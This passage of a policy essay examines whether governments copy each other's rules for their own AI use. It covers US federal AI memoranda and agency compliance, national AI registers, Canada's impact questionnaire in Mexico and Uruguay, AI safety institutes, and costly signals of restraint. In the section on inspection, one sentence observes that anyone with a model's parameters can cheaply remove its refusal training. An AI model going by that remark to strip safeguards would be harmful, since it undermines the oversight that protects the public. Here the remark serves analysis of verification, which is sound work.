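MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, found that the replacement closely followed the repealed guidance. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, who compared the two texts in detail, explains in *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026) that a single category of "high-impact" AI replaced the previous two, but that both administrations required testing, an impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, staff training and human oversight. The replacement also kept the chief AI officers and the yearly lists of uses. Nearly every step the American agency has to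 take in the fraud example has an equivalent in the Biden version.

Most of the dropped provisions had protected individuals. The new memorandum, M-25-21, contains no general right to opt out of an automated decision, and it replaced the requirement for a plain-language public notice with looser provisions about feedback. Scanning faces in a public space may still count as a high-impact use, but the memorandum does not guarantee air travellers the choice to decline that Harris had promised them. It also has no separate set of duties on equity, though agencies must still record likely effects on civil rights and plan how to deal with unlawful discrimination. Someone who suffers discrimination now has to rely more on appealing afterwards.

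Langevin also considers the new test for waivers more permissive, but the evidence for this is weaker, because the new grounds (an increase in overall risk or "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations") are almost the same as those the White House described in 2024. The exemption for pilots more clearly loosens the rules. An agency could put off the strict duties by repeatedly relabeling a system as a pilot, although the memorandum limits a pilot's size and length and requires the agency to track it.

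The stated purpose changed most. Vought presents the memorandum as part of a policy to advance American "global AI dominance", and a White House fact sheet recast chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". Agencies are to buy American AI where they can. The memorandum contains no invitation for other countries to follow it. By 2026, the United States had kept much of the conduct Harris described but had stopped offering it as an example to other governments.

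Agencies were still reporting under M-25-21 in the spring of 2026. The General Services Administration introduced a contract clause that October, which adds duties for suppliers but does not change those of the agencies.

### The deadline of April 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to show that their high-impact systems met the minimum practices or stop using those systems. The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. Their responses ranged from detailed reports to no reply, according to *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* (2026).

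The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the hospitals in Harris's example of a biased diagnostic tool, reported the most. It completed the nine compliance entries for each of 90 high-impact systems in use, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast examinations. It also withdrew four others, either retiring them or moving them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short, and NASA said it had removed such uses from its list. These withdrawals are the best sign that the rules changed what agencies did, because without a deadline an agency has little reason to switch off a system that its staff already use.

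Other agencies avoided the duties by reclassifying their systems. The Department of Energy relabeled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may have been correct, since an office assistant is seldom used to decide anyone's rights, but outsiders cannot tell from the published lists whether they were sensible corrections or evasions. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses.

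A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but NASA's own list showed that nobody had completed the independent review and that monitoring was still in development. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. Under the memorandum, an agency in that position should have obtained a waiver or stopped using the system. But FedScoop found only one waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Department of Energy did not classify as high-impact.

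The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had posted no updated lists and did not reply to FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security's silence matters most because its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against a database to identify them, a law enforcement use that the memorandum covers. A partial government shutdown had hampered the department for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, did not accept that as an excuse because officials had known about the deadline for a year.

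A department whose list is missing may have tested carefully and be late to publish, and a completed form does not prove that the tests were good. But other countries can learn only from what they can see, and in April 2026 they could see far more about how the United States handles a tool for reading medical scans than about how it handles one for identifying people in the street.

Poor compliance is not new either. Langevin cites a 2023 study of federal AI governance that could verify fewer than 40 per cent of the actions required by the main laws and orders. Almost half of agencies had failed to publish the required lists of their AI uses. She attributes much of the problem to staffing. Large departments have lawyers, engineers and review boards, but the small Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which deals with people on probation and parole in Washington, was still drafting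 its procedures. If she is right, staffing explains more of the gap between rule and practice than a change of president does. A poorer country that copied the American rules would face a more severe shortage of staff.

### Whether a changeable example can be credible

Other governments have reason to be wary of following a country whose policy may not outlast the next election. The political scientist Rachel Myrick surveyed people in Britain for *The Reputational Consequences of Polarization for American Foreign Policy* (2022) and found that prompting them to think about American polarisation worsened their view of Britain's relations with the United States. In her book *Polarization and International Politics* (2025), she argues that extreme partisanship weakens the advantages democracies usually have abroad, such as stable policy and reliable commitments to allies. An ally can expect a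 new leader to keep most of the last one's promises if the country's parties largely agree, but if they are bitterly divided, the new leader's supporters may reward him for breaking those promises.

Some evidence suggests a similar discount for AI. Langevin reports a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 53 per cent of people across the countries polled trusted the EU to regulate AI, against 37 per cent for the United States. But that question was about regulation, and people may distrust the United States for reasons unrelated to polarisation. Both surveys also measured public opinion, and a Canadian official deciding whether to adopt a testing procedure may care very little whether the public trusts the United States.

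How much the discount matters depends on what the follower needs from the leader. A state that gives up a weapon because its rival has promised to do the same is in danger if the rival changes its mind. But if a welfare ministry copies an American test for biased fraud scores, the test will work just as well after the next American election, and the ministry's own citizens will benefit. If foreign officials treat American practice as evidence about what works, they need the agencies' results more than a reliable president. Polarisation does more harm when the example is meant to show commitment, as Harris's was when she called on all nations to follow it.

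A year is too short, though, to produce many results for other governments to learn from. A minister abroad who had cited M-24-10 in early 2025 to persuade reluctant colleagues would have had to explain in April why Washington had withdrawn it. She could have pointed to the similarities between M-24-10 and its replacement, but her opponents would have had a simpler argument in the withdrawal itself.

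Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights campaign group, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same events. He told FedScoop that the continuity between the administrations points to widespread support for guardrails and suggests that people do not see them as partisan. His argument is persuasive because President Trump had strong political reasons to discard these rules. He revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, from which they came, on his first day back in office, yet his officials kept the testing, assessments and appeals. A government that keeps a rival's rules is unlikely to be doing so merely to look good to its own supporters, so the surviving duties are better evidence of a norm than the original announcement was.

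Judging by the changes between the two texts, both American parties seem to support testing a system before use and having someone independent check it, but not opt-outs or special duties on equity. A foreign government choosing what to borrow could reasonably expect testing and independent checks to remain in American practice for longer.

Continuity also has less flattering explanations. Congress had already passed laws requiring OMB to issue guidance and agencies to list their AI uses. Agencies must also publish compliance plans every two years until 2036. The lists date from an executive order that Trump signed in December 2020, so he was partly keeping his own policy. By 2025 the agencies also had chief AI officers and review boards in place, and starting again would have meant more work than editing the existing text. Finally, keeping a duty that agencies can ignore is little burden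 on an administration. That last explanation would be weaker if the White House had publicly pressed the five silent departments to explain themselves, because Finnemore and Sikkink treat the justifications people feel obliged to give for breaking a norm as evidence that the norm exists.

Agreement between two American administrations is also agreement within a single state. It may show that the United States has a settled domestic standard for some uses of AI, but it does not show whether the US government thinks worse of foreign governments that do not test their systems.

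Few of the other countries offer a comparable test of whether such rules survive a change of government. Canada's directive has been in force since 2019 and officials have reviewed it four times, but the Liberal Party has governed throughout. Australia's policy has existed only under Labor. Labour took power in Britain in July 2024 and kept the transparency standard that the Conservatives had made mandatory. However, the two British parties had never fought over the standard as the American parties had over Biden's order.

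Canada's experience shows that a government can keep a rule in force by revising it regularly rather than repealing it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official sign a statement of compliance for each system, that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary, and that the government define unacceptable uses, such as policing someone solely because of a predicted crime score. It also proposed dropping the duty to release source code. IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List*, a note from an advertising trade body, records that the government updated the directive the following summer. The official guidance to the impact questionnaire now refers to a second reporting duty that the older text lacked, so at least the compliance statement seems to have been adopted. A foreign official who had copied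 the 2019 directive would have had to keep up with these changes, but would not have had to explain why Canada had abandoned it.

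## Have these rules and institutions been copied?

Documents show that officials in Mexico and Uruguay copied from Canada's rules. Such records are rare. Usually the only sign that one government has copied another's approach to AI is that their rules look alike.

Das and Guha list some better kinds of evidence: a borrowed template, technical assistance, membership of the same professional networks, and officials' accounts of how they made their choices. Borrowed text is the most convincing, particularly if it contains something that makes sense only in the country it came from. Officials' accounts are weaker, because officials may cite a respected country to make their decision look sound. Technical assistance and shared networks show that two governments were in contact, but not that either followed the other's conduct. Timing can rule out copying if the supposed copy came first, but the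 fact that a rule came later is very weak evidence that it was copied.

### What AI registers have in common

Das and Guha compared 8,368 records of AI systems in 72 countries. The records came from 14 national registers and two international collections, and the American register supplied 43 per cent of them. The registers use different column headings, so they sorted the headings into 23 fields, such as the system's name, data or legal basis, and noted which fields each register had.

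The registers mostly share basic descriptions. All 16 sources give each system's name and the organisation responsible for it, 15 give the type of technology, and 14 include a description and the stage the system has reached. Very few have fields that would help someone challenge a system. Only the American register has a field for appeals, while two have fields for risks (the Netherlands and the United States), two for legal basis (France and the Netherlands) and two for external evaluation (France and the United States). Almost anyone listing government software would record its name and owner, so the shared fields are weak evidence of copying. A second register with a field for appeals would be stronger evidence.

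Das and Guha measured how alike two registers are by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of fields both have divided by the number at least one has. Registers with ten and eight fields, six of them in common, have twelve different fields between them and score 6/12, or 0.5. Identical sets of fields score 1. The 120 possible pairs scored between 0.21 and 0.85, with an average of 0.53. The registers did not fall into clear regional groups. Chile and Colombia were the closest pair, which might suggest borrowing between neighbours, but the next closest were Mexico's register and Public Sector Tech Watch, a mainly European collection.

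If governments tend to copy whatever model is current, registers that began at about the same time should be more alike. The 82 pairs that began within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.540, against 0.504 for the other 38. To see whether chance could explain this gap of 0.036, Das and Guha used a permutation test, shuffling the starting years among the registers at random and recalculating the gap each time. They shuffled whole registers because each one appears in 15 pairs, so one unusual register can affect 15 scores. About 18 in every 100 shuffles gave a gap at least as large as the real one (p = 0.184). Researchers usually want fewer than 5 in 100 before they rule out chance.

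The test therefore found no evidence that registers from the same period resemble one another more than registers from different periods do, but it could easily have missed copying. With only 16 sources, a few copies would hardly change the result. If five of the 82 same-period pairs had been exact copies instead of average matches, that group's average similarity would have been only about 0.03 higher. Copying a much older register would have narrowed the gap between the two groups, because it would have raised the average for pairs from different periods.

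The similarity measure also gives a low score when one government copies only part of another's register. Argentina's register has five of the 23 fields and the American one has 21. Even if Argentine officials had taken all five from the American register, the pair would score only 5/21, or 0.24, close to the bottom of the range. Das and Guha call the comparison exploratory.

A government can also copy a register's format without disclosing much. The American register has the most fields, but the average record has only 55 per cent of them filled in, and few records have an entry for appeals. Britain's national register and the British part of Public Sector Tech Watch each have more than 130 records, yet Das and Guha could confirm only six systems that appear in both. They may have missed some matches because the names differ, but if the true overlap is that small, neither list can be close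 to complete.

### How many governments have adopted the practices

Das and Guha's count of 17 national registers is far below the one-third mark, and it includes some doubtful cases. They could not use three of the 17 in their comparison, because Australia's requires special membership and they found no official dataset behind the Chinese and Indian search pages. Singapore's is a list of technology on offer, and nearly half of its entries come from one university. But their list leaves out Estonia and South Korea, which the OECD counts as having open registers. Adding them would raise the total to 19, or 10 per cent of UN members.

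Adoption is higher among rich countries, but it falls as the commitment becomes more demanding. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) covers 36 member countries, excluding the United States and Germany, using data from 2023 and 2024. It found that 21 had acknowledged that transparency about algorithms matters, 11 had a law or standard on it, and only six had an open register: Canada, Estonia, France, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Three countries, Australia, Canada and Estonia, have mandatory repositories of AI uses. A repository can be internal, which is why Australia is not among the six with open registers.

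Risk assessment before use is the practice closest to becoming a norm in this group. Fourteen of the 36 countries require it, or 39 per cent, just above the one-third mark. Eleven countries audit systems after launch, and eight have a way for citizens to give feedback or complain.

These figures will probably rise, but the increase may be weak evidence that governments are following one another's example. The OECD found that many governments were developing such controls, some to comply with the EU's AI Act. If a finance ministry in Lisbon starts to assess its AI systems because EU law requires it, it is not following Canada, even if its questionnaire resembles Canada's.

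### The same words in national strategies

Governments resemble one another most in their general statements about AI. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, found that 95 countries had published a national AI strategy by the end of 2025. They analysed the goals, proposed means and endorsed principles in 74 documents available in English, including updated versions from the same country.

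Support for national AI research appears in 71 of the 74 strategies and ethical use of AI in 68. Commitments that would limit what a government does are much less common. Human rights appear as a goal in 23, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation. Respect for human dignity is a principle in fewer than 35, as is diversity and inclusion. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language but do little to act on it.

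The early strategies of Canada, China and Finland, all from 2017, may have given later governments the language to use. But governments also had a common template from May 2019, when OECD members adopted AI principles covering human rights, fairness, transparency and accountability. According to the OECD's *Efforts to develop a responsible, trustworthy and human-centric approach*, 46 countries came to adhere to these principles, and the G20 group of large economies drew its own directly from them. A ministry could take a paragraph on ethics from these principles without looking at how any government behaved.

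Faveri and Bhasin also say the convergence accelerated after 2020, which is hard to judge from their data. They plotted how many strategies each year contained a given element, but the number of strategies published varied from 3 in 2017 to 18 in 2019, and they acknowledge that such totals can mislead.

Faveri and Bhasin's best regional case is Africa, where national strategies closely match the African Union's. They think governments with little AI expertise may have used the continental strategy as a blueprint. But the African Union adopted it only in July 2024, so it can't explain anything in earlier national strategies, and its drafters may have borrowed from those. Faveri and Bhasin say that the causes of convergence remain underexplored.

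None of this is direct evidence about rules for a government's own use of AI. The 74 documents are national plans, and the study left out strategies that cover only a government's own use, such as the one for Canada's federal public service.

### Canada's questionnaire in Mexico and Uruguay

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the questionnaire that sets a system's impact level, provides the clearest evidence of copying. The OECD studied 17 governments in Latin America and the Caribbean and found that only Mexico and Uruguay had issued guidelines for assessing the impact of algorithms in public administration, and both had borrowed from Canada.

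According to the OECD, Mexico's guide is based on Canada's directive and its questionnaire. Officials answer questions about a system's data, the process it is part of, its autonomy, and its effects on people and government operations. Their answers give the system a score and one of four impact levels, as in Canada. At the highest level, an agency must register the system with the Digital Government Unit, test it every three months while it is in use, and publish information on its effectiveness every six months.

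The OECD's *Principles and Impact Analysis Guide for the Development and Use of Systems* records that Mexico published its document in November 2018, before Canada issued its directive in 2019, so Mexican officials must have worked from drafts. An early version of the questionnaire, preserved on the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, refers to a "proposed" directive. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* gives 2020 as the year the directive took effect, presumably because departments had a year to prepare. Mexico therefore copied the text before any Canadian department had to follow it, so Canadian conduct cannot have persuaded Mexican officials.

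It is also unclear whether Mexican agencies used the guide much. The government that wrote it left office the following month, and the OECD could not tell whether the next government supported it. The OECD classes the guide as self-regulation and had recorded no evaluation of it as of September 2022.

Uruguay's case is better documented. Agesic, the government's digital agency, filled in a form to register software called "AIA-uruguay". The form, *Formulario para nueva solución* (2021), names the Government of Canada as the developer, describes Uruguay's changes as mainly a translation into Spanish, and refers readers to the Canadian project's own pages for further documentation.

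Agesic had also issued the questions as a written guide, the Government of Uruguay's *Preguntas para la evaluación del Estudio de Impacto Algorítmico (EIA)* (2020). One question appears to contain a translation error. It asks whether the team will carry out a gender-based analysis "además de los datos" ("in addition to the data"). Canadian officials use a method called Gender-based Analysis Plus, which examines how a policy affects different groups of people, and the translator seems to have read "Plus" as "in addition to".

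According to Agesic, the officials who drafted Uruguay's AI strategy began by studying the experience of countries such as Canada and Italy, including their working processes and documents. GovTech Review's *NZ Govt launches major algorithm review* also lists Canada and Uruguay among seven countries that were working together on digital technology and human rights.

But Uruguay did not copy the duties that make the assessment binding in Canada. Its government offers the guide as a model for project managers and suggests that they meet afterwards to discuss the answers. The guide has no scores or impact levels, so worrying answers do not trigger any requirement. It is meant for systems that use machine learning, whereas Canada's directive also covers many systems that run on fixed rules. On the software form, Agesic entered only a dash for time in production, so the form does not show that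 any agency had used the tool on a real project.

These two cases still count against the view that only large powers influence other governments' rules. Neither Mexico nor Uruguay needed to adopt the questionnaire to sell anything in Canada. A lender, the Inter-American Development Bank, did help to advertise the tool by including it in a software catalogue (IDB, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*). But listing free software puts far less pressure on a government than refusing to fund a dam without an environmental assessment.

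The tool probably appealed mainly because it was finished, free and easy to adapt. The Government of Canada asks outside users of its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* only for notice of the licence and attribution where appropriate. OECD OPSI's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an entry in a collection of tools for public officials, notes that the tool "can be remixed". A government that wants foreign agencies to assess their AI may therefore achieve more by publishing a usable form than by promoting its own record.

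Copies of this kind can go out of date. The archived version of Canada's questionnaire had about 57 questions, and by May 2026 the government had expanded it to 106. Uruguay's 2020 guide has about 50. Uruguayan officials would have to translate the later questions themselves, including ones about how a system performs for people with different personal characteristics.

### New Zealand and the limits of resemblance

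New Zealand also has an algorithm impact assessment, but the evidence that it copied Canada is much weaker. In July 2020 the government published an Algorithm Charter, a set of commitments for agencies. *NZ Government Use Of Algorithms*, an article by the law firm Buddle Findlay, reports that while officials were developing the charter, France was the only country they could identify with a law requiring transparency about algorithms, and French agencies were struggling to apply it to existing systems. The article describes Canada as proposing a softer approach. If the French difficulties influenced New Zealand's choice of a charter over a law, New Zealand learned from another government's conduct, though nobody had offered that conduct as a model.

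The charter was also a commitment under the Open Government Partnership, an international body through which governments publish plans to become more transparent. Uruguay's observatory of government AI also came out of a Partnership commitment, according to Agesic's *Recomendaciones sobre Transparencia Algorítmica*. Membership may therefore have encouraged both governments to disclose more, without either copying the other.

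According to data.govt.nz's *Is this algorithm harmful?*, the assessment resulted from an independent review of the charter, which found that agencies needed a more detailed way to assess risk. A consultant at Simply Privacy, a New Zealand firm, developed the assessment. She may well have known the Canadian questionnaire, but their similar names do not show that she used it.

New Zealand's practice seems to lag behind its documents. *Re-Engineering New Zealand Government Guidance for Trustworthy AI System Delivery*, a white paper that criticises the lack of enforcement, states that no agency has published a completed assessment. Agencies may have completed some privately, but foreign officials would not be able to read them.

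### From city registers to national ones

Amsterdam and Helsinki are often credited with starting the spread of AI registers. The two cities launched theirs together in September 2020 with help from Saidot, a Finnish company, so neither simply copied the other. Das and Guha note that Nantes, Antibes, Lyon and other cities followed, then national governments and international bodies.

The strongest evidence of copying comes from other cities. In 2023 Eurocities, a network of large European cities, published a common data format for algorithm registers, based on those of Amsterdam and Helsinki. Barcelona, Rotterdam and Sofia were among the cities that worked on it. Their officials were adapting a format already in use, whereas Mexico used a Canadian draft, so this is a better case of following a working example.

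The French cities are weaker evidence of copying. France had a law on algorithmic transparency before the two registers opened, so officials in Nantes or Lyon had a legal reason to publish information about their algorithms regardless of what Amsterdam did. They may have borrowed the format but published the information because of French law.

The link to national registers is even weaker. The Netherlands has one of the largest, with 1,507 records in Das and Guha's data, and Dutch officials almost certainly knew about Amsterdam's. But the child benefit scandal gave them a separate, strong reason to make government algorithms public. Finland, where Helsinki's register began, is not among the 17 countries with national registers. If a well-known example at home did not lead the Finnish government to open one, it probably had little influence on governments further away.

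### The AI safety institutes

Governments have copied a type of organisation, the AI safety institute. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the first on 26 October 2023. Its job was to test the most advanced AI models for dangers such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Six days later, while visiting London for Britain's AI safety summit, Harris announced an American institute. Japan opened one in February 2024, and Canada and South Korea followed that November.

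These institutes mainly test companies' models and don't restrict how government agencies use AI. A government that opens one therefore sets an example of spending public money on testing, but not of limiting its own use of AI.

The institutes' shared name and purpose, and the short time between their launches, make independent invention unlikely. The American institute is the exception, because six days was too short for Washington to learn from British results, and both governments were probably planning their institutes at the same time. The later founders had a template and a group to join. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement on co-operation in AI safety science, which led to an international network of institutes. When its members first met, in San Francisco that November, they presented a joint test of one of Meta's Llama models. Britain had also released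 its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. A country that opened an institute could therefore share in the others' methods, which gave it a practical reason to imitate respected states.

The two leading governments then changed course. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not focus on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against "burdensome" regulation of American technology by other governments. That December the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,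 Evaluation and Science.

The testing of advanced models remained, especially for risks to national security. Governments have their own reasons to do this, since a model that helps terrorists make a weapon threatens the country that tests it as much as any other. The fact that testing continued is therefore weak evidence about whether other countries' example sustained it. The network's change of name is better evidence of copying, because it suggests that members had adopted the word "safety" partly to match the leading governments and dropped it once those governments had.

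### How far each kind of copying went

The cases differ in how strong the evidence of copying is and in how much the followers adopted. The table sorts them by the levels set out at the start: shared words, a binding rule, actual practice and a sense of obligation.

| What spread | Best evidence of copying | Highest level shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical language in national strategies | Similar wording, with the OECD's principles as a likely common source | Words |
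| Canada's questionnaire in Mexico | The OECD names Canada's directive as its basis | Words: a guide classed as self-regulation, with no evaluation |
| Canada's questionnaire in Uruguay | Agesic's form names Canada as the developer | Words: a voluntary guide, with no recorded use |
| Algorithm assessment in New Zealand | A similar name, but an official account of domestic origins | Words: detailed guidance, with no published assessments |
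| Risk assessment before use in OECD countries | None beyond similarity; EU law explains some of the growth | Binding rule in 14 of 36 countries |
| National AI registers | Similar basic fields only | Practice, though often incomplete; binding in a few countries |
| City AI registers | A common format based on Amsterdam and Helsinki | Practice |
| AI safety institutes | Shared name, network and joint testing | Practice, under changed names |

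In two cases, Mexico and Uruguay, documents prove that a national government's rules for its own use of AI were copied, but these are among the cases where adoption went least far. Governments and cities that did adopt a practice usually had another reason, such as a scandal at home, a legal duty or the benefits of working together.

None of the cases reaches the level of obligation, which would require a government that closed its register or stopped assessing its systems to feel that it owed other governments an explanation. The renaming of the American institute could have revealed such a feeling, because the United States had helped to found the network and its partners had adopted the same name. Lutnick's stated reasons were about freeing American innovators from censorship and regulation, and he did not present the change as something he might need to justify to other members of the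 network.

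## Does self-restraint bring rivals along, or only allies?

Uruguay risked nothing by translating Canada's impact questionnaire, whatever Canada did afterwards. But a military that gives up a weapon, or makes its officers wait for a second opinion before they fire, may give an advantage to a rival that does not do the same. The rival's officials will want to know whether the restraint is real and likely to last. An announcement does little to convince them, since a state that planned to cheat would make the same one.

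A costly signal is meant to get around this problem. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI. It distinguishes four kinds of signal, following political scientist Kai Quek's scheme in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). They differ in when the state bears the burden and whether its later conduct changes the burden's size.

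| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Traditional example | Example from AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Mobilising troops | Building test facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, often repeatedly | No | Maintaining a military base abroad | Continuing checks on AI systems |
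| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, it can recover some of the cost | Bomb shelters, which reduce losses if war comes | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

Rules for a government's own use of AI combine all four kinds of costly signal. When Harris announced the American rules in 2024, she tied the government's hands a little, because dropping the rules would be embarrassing. Setting up review boards is a sunk cost, while monitoring AI systems and publishing a list of them every year are instalment costs. Some of the expense is reducible, since an agency that tests a fraud tool properly may avoid having to refund wrongful debts.

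None of these costs is large, though, and most of the money buys something the government wants anyway. Even a government that intends to use AI ruthlessly against other countries wants its hospital software to read scans correctly. Patell and Guest (2026) make a similar point in *Demonstrating Restraint* about research into getting AI models to follow written specifications of how they should behave. Developers and governments want obedient models anyway, so paying for this research reveals little about a government's intentions unless the government also publicly promises restraint.

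Experiments give only moderate support to the theory. Quek found that each of the four kinds of cost can make a signal more credible when the cost is high, and that reducible costs can do so even when it is low. But *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three earlier experiments in which players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents did not give way as those players expected. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon surveyed members of Israel's parliament for *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* and found that both tying hands and sinking costs affected how members judged a state's resolve. However, resolve is a willingness to fight, and a signal that makes a threat believable may not make a promise to hold back believable.

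### What a rival learns from a rule

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a state is truly restrained. The state then adopts a cheap rule, which restrained states adopt 90 per cent of the time and other states 60 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such states, 40 would be restrained and 36 of those would adopt the rule. Of the 60 others, 36 would adopt it too. The rival should therefore revise its belief as follows:

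(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.72 = 50 per cent

Now suppose the rule is costly. Restrained states adopt it 80 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the cheap rule because the sacrifice hurts them as well, but other states adopt it only 10 per cent of the time:

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.32 / 0.38 = 84 per cent

The figures are invented, but they show that a rule's burden matters only because it deters unrestrained states more than restrained ones. Restrained states are eight times as likely as unrestrained states to adopt the burdensome rule, but only one and a half times as likely to adopt the easy one.

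A state can reveal more by refusing an easy rule than by adopting it. Of the 100 states, 28 would refuse the easy rule, and only four of those would be restrained. A refusal would therefore lower the rival's belief that the state is restrained from 40 to 14 per cent, almost as far as refusing the demanding rule would (13 per cent).

The same signal also affects allies and rivals differently. An ally that already thought restraint 80 per cent likely would be 97 per cent sure after seeing the state adopt the costly rule, while a hostile government that began at 5 per cent would reach only 30 per cent. Even a rival that is convinced may not follow, because it may decide that it can now safely move ahead.

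### What outsiders cannot see

The demanding rule works as a signal only if other governments can tell whether agencies obey it. If they can't, an unrestrained state can publish the rule, ignore it and avoid most of the burden. Suppose 10 per cent of unrestrained states would adopt the rule if they had to follow it, but 60 per cent would if they could ignore it. When states can ignore the rule, adoption would raise the rival's belief that the state is restrained from 40 to only 47 per cent, a smaller rise than the undemanding rule produced.

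Much government use of AI is hard to observe in this way. The published rules largely exclude defence and intelligence agencies, and even the civilian lists have gaps. Diplomats can learn that a military uses a particular tool without learning how carefully it does so. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that experts at a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026 discussed the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used to help identify targets in Iran. A foreign government can't tell from this how long officers spent checking each target.

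Inspection would help, but Patell and Guest point out that a rival would have to verify both that the AI systems it had heard of could not or would not do what it feared, and that no other powerful systems existed. The second might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country to rule out secret data centres. Even the first is difficult, because anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply remove its training to refuse certain requests. Inspectors would therefore also have to confirm that nobody had changed the model since their visit. A state that let inspectors see enough to settle these doubts might also show them how to build the system. CSET likewise warns of tension between transparency and security.

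### Promising not to use an overwhelming advantage

Patell and Guest apply the four kinds of signal to an extreme case, in which AI might one day give the United States enough of an advantage to threaten the survival of other states. Its adversaries might then attack first to prevent this. By "restraint" Patell and Guest mean a decision not to pose such a threat even if the United States gains the power to do so, and they ask how an American government could make that decision believable.

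They identify two obstacles. The first, the power shift problem, is that breaking a promise may do a state serious harm today but little harm later, when it has become far more powerful. The second, the type shift problem, is that the people in charge may be replaced, or may change their minds as dominance becomes achievable.

The first obstacle seriously weakens public promises. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments can do little to a country that no longer needs them. Sunk costs help even less, because the usual logic of signalling reverses. When states make threats, those that really mean to fight are more willing to accept a cost to be believed. When a state promises restraint, an aggressive government gains more than a restrained one from avoiding an attack while it prepares, so it will readily accept the cost too. In the worked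 example, unrestrained states would then adopt the costly rule at least as often as restrained ones, so seeing a state adopt it would not reassure the rival. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. The United States could, for instance, keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked an adversary, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and an aggressive state with overwhelming power might take them back by force. Patell and Guest accept that this arrangement is far outside normal national security policy.

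Patell and Guest also discuss rules for how the government uses AI internally, which are closer to own-use rules. The government could publish how it changes a model's specification and limit access to any model without the usual guarantees. Officials who wanted to misuse a model would then have to get past these procedures, which Patell and Guest consider a minor obstacle but still an obstacle. Congress could also demand more say over the use of force, so that a president who broke a promise would meet more opposition.

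Their conclusion is more hopeful than this list suggests. An adversary may doubt that such an advantage is possible, or that the United States will get it or would use it. In that case, several weak signals together might make war less attractive without removing all suspicion. This argument is theoretical and has not been tested on real governments. For most AI in use today, a broken promise would bring much smaller gains, so the power shift problem is less serious. The repeal of the American agency rules after a year showed that the type shift problem remains.

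### A pledge not to shoot down satellites

Harris also announced the clearest recent example of self-restraint with a weapon. On 18 April 2022 she committed the United States "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent" anti-satellite missile tests, in which a missile flies straight at a satellite without going into orbit first. It was the first such pledge by a spacefaring country, and the administration wanted it to become an international norm, as Kimball reported in *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022).

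Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own old satellites and created more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. Seven people on the International Space Station took shelter in their capsules. Such debris can stay in orbit for decades, and more than 2,500 pieces from a Chinese test in 2007 were still there 18 years later.

The United States gave up little with this pledge. It had last destroyed a satellite with a missile in 2008, and the pledge stated what had been implicit policy since then, according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that the country had not stated an intention to field a weapon specifically for this purpose since the Cold War, and that the wording still allowed tests against simulated targets. According to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing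 the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, the pledge also does not rule out shooting down a satellite in wartime.

American forces also kept their missile-defence interceptors, one of which they had adapted for the 2008 shot. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* explains that hitting a satellite can be easier than hitting a missile, because a satellite follows a predictable path and an incoming missile may release decoys. The United States also relies so heavily on satellites that it gains a great deal if everyone stops making debris.

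The pledge was therefore closer to the easy rule than to the demanding one, though it did give something up. Washington had long resisted legal limits on these weapons, partly because they might restrict missile defence. In 1985 Congress barred American tests for as long as Moscow held off, and the next year President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban. Other states would also know if the United States broke the pledge, because they can track the debris from a test and trace it to whoever fired the missile. Rules for government AI lack this advantage.

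### Who joined, and who did not

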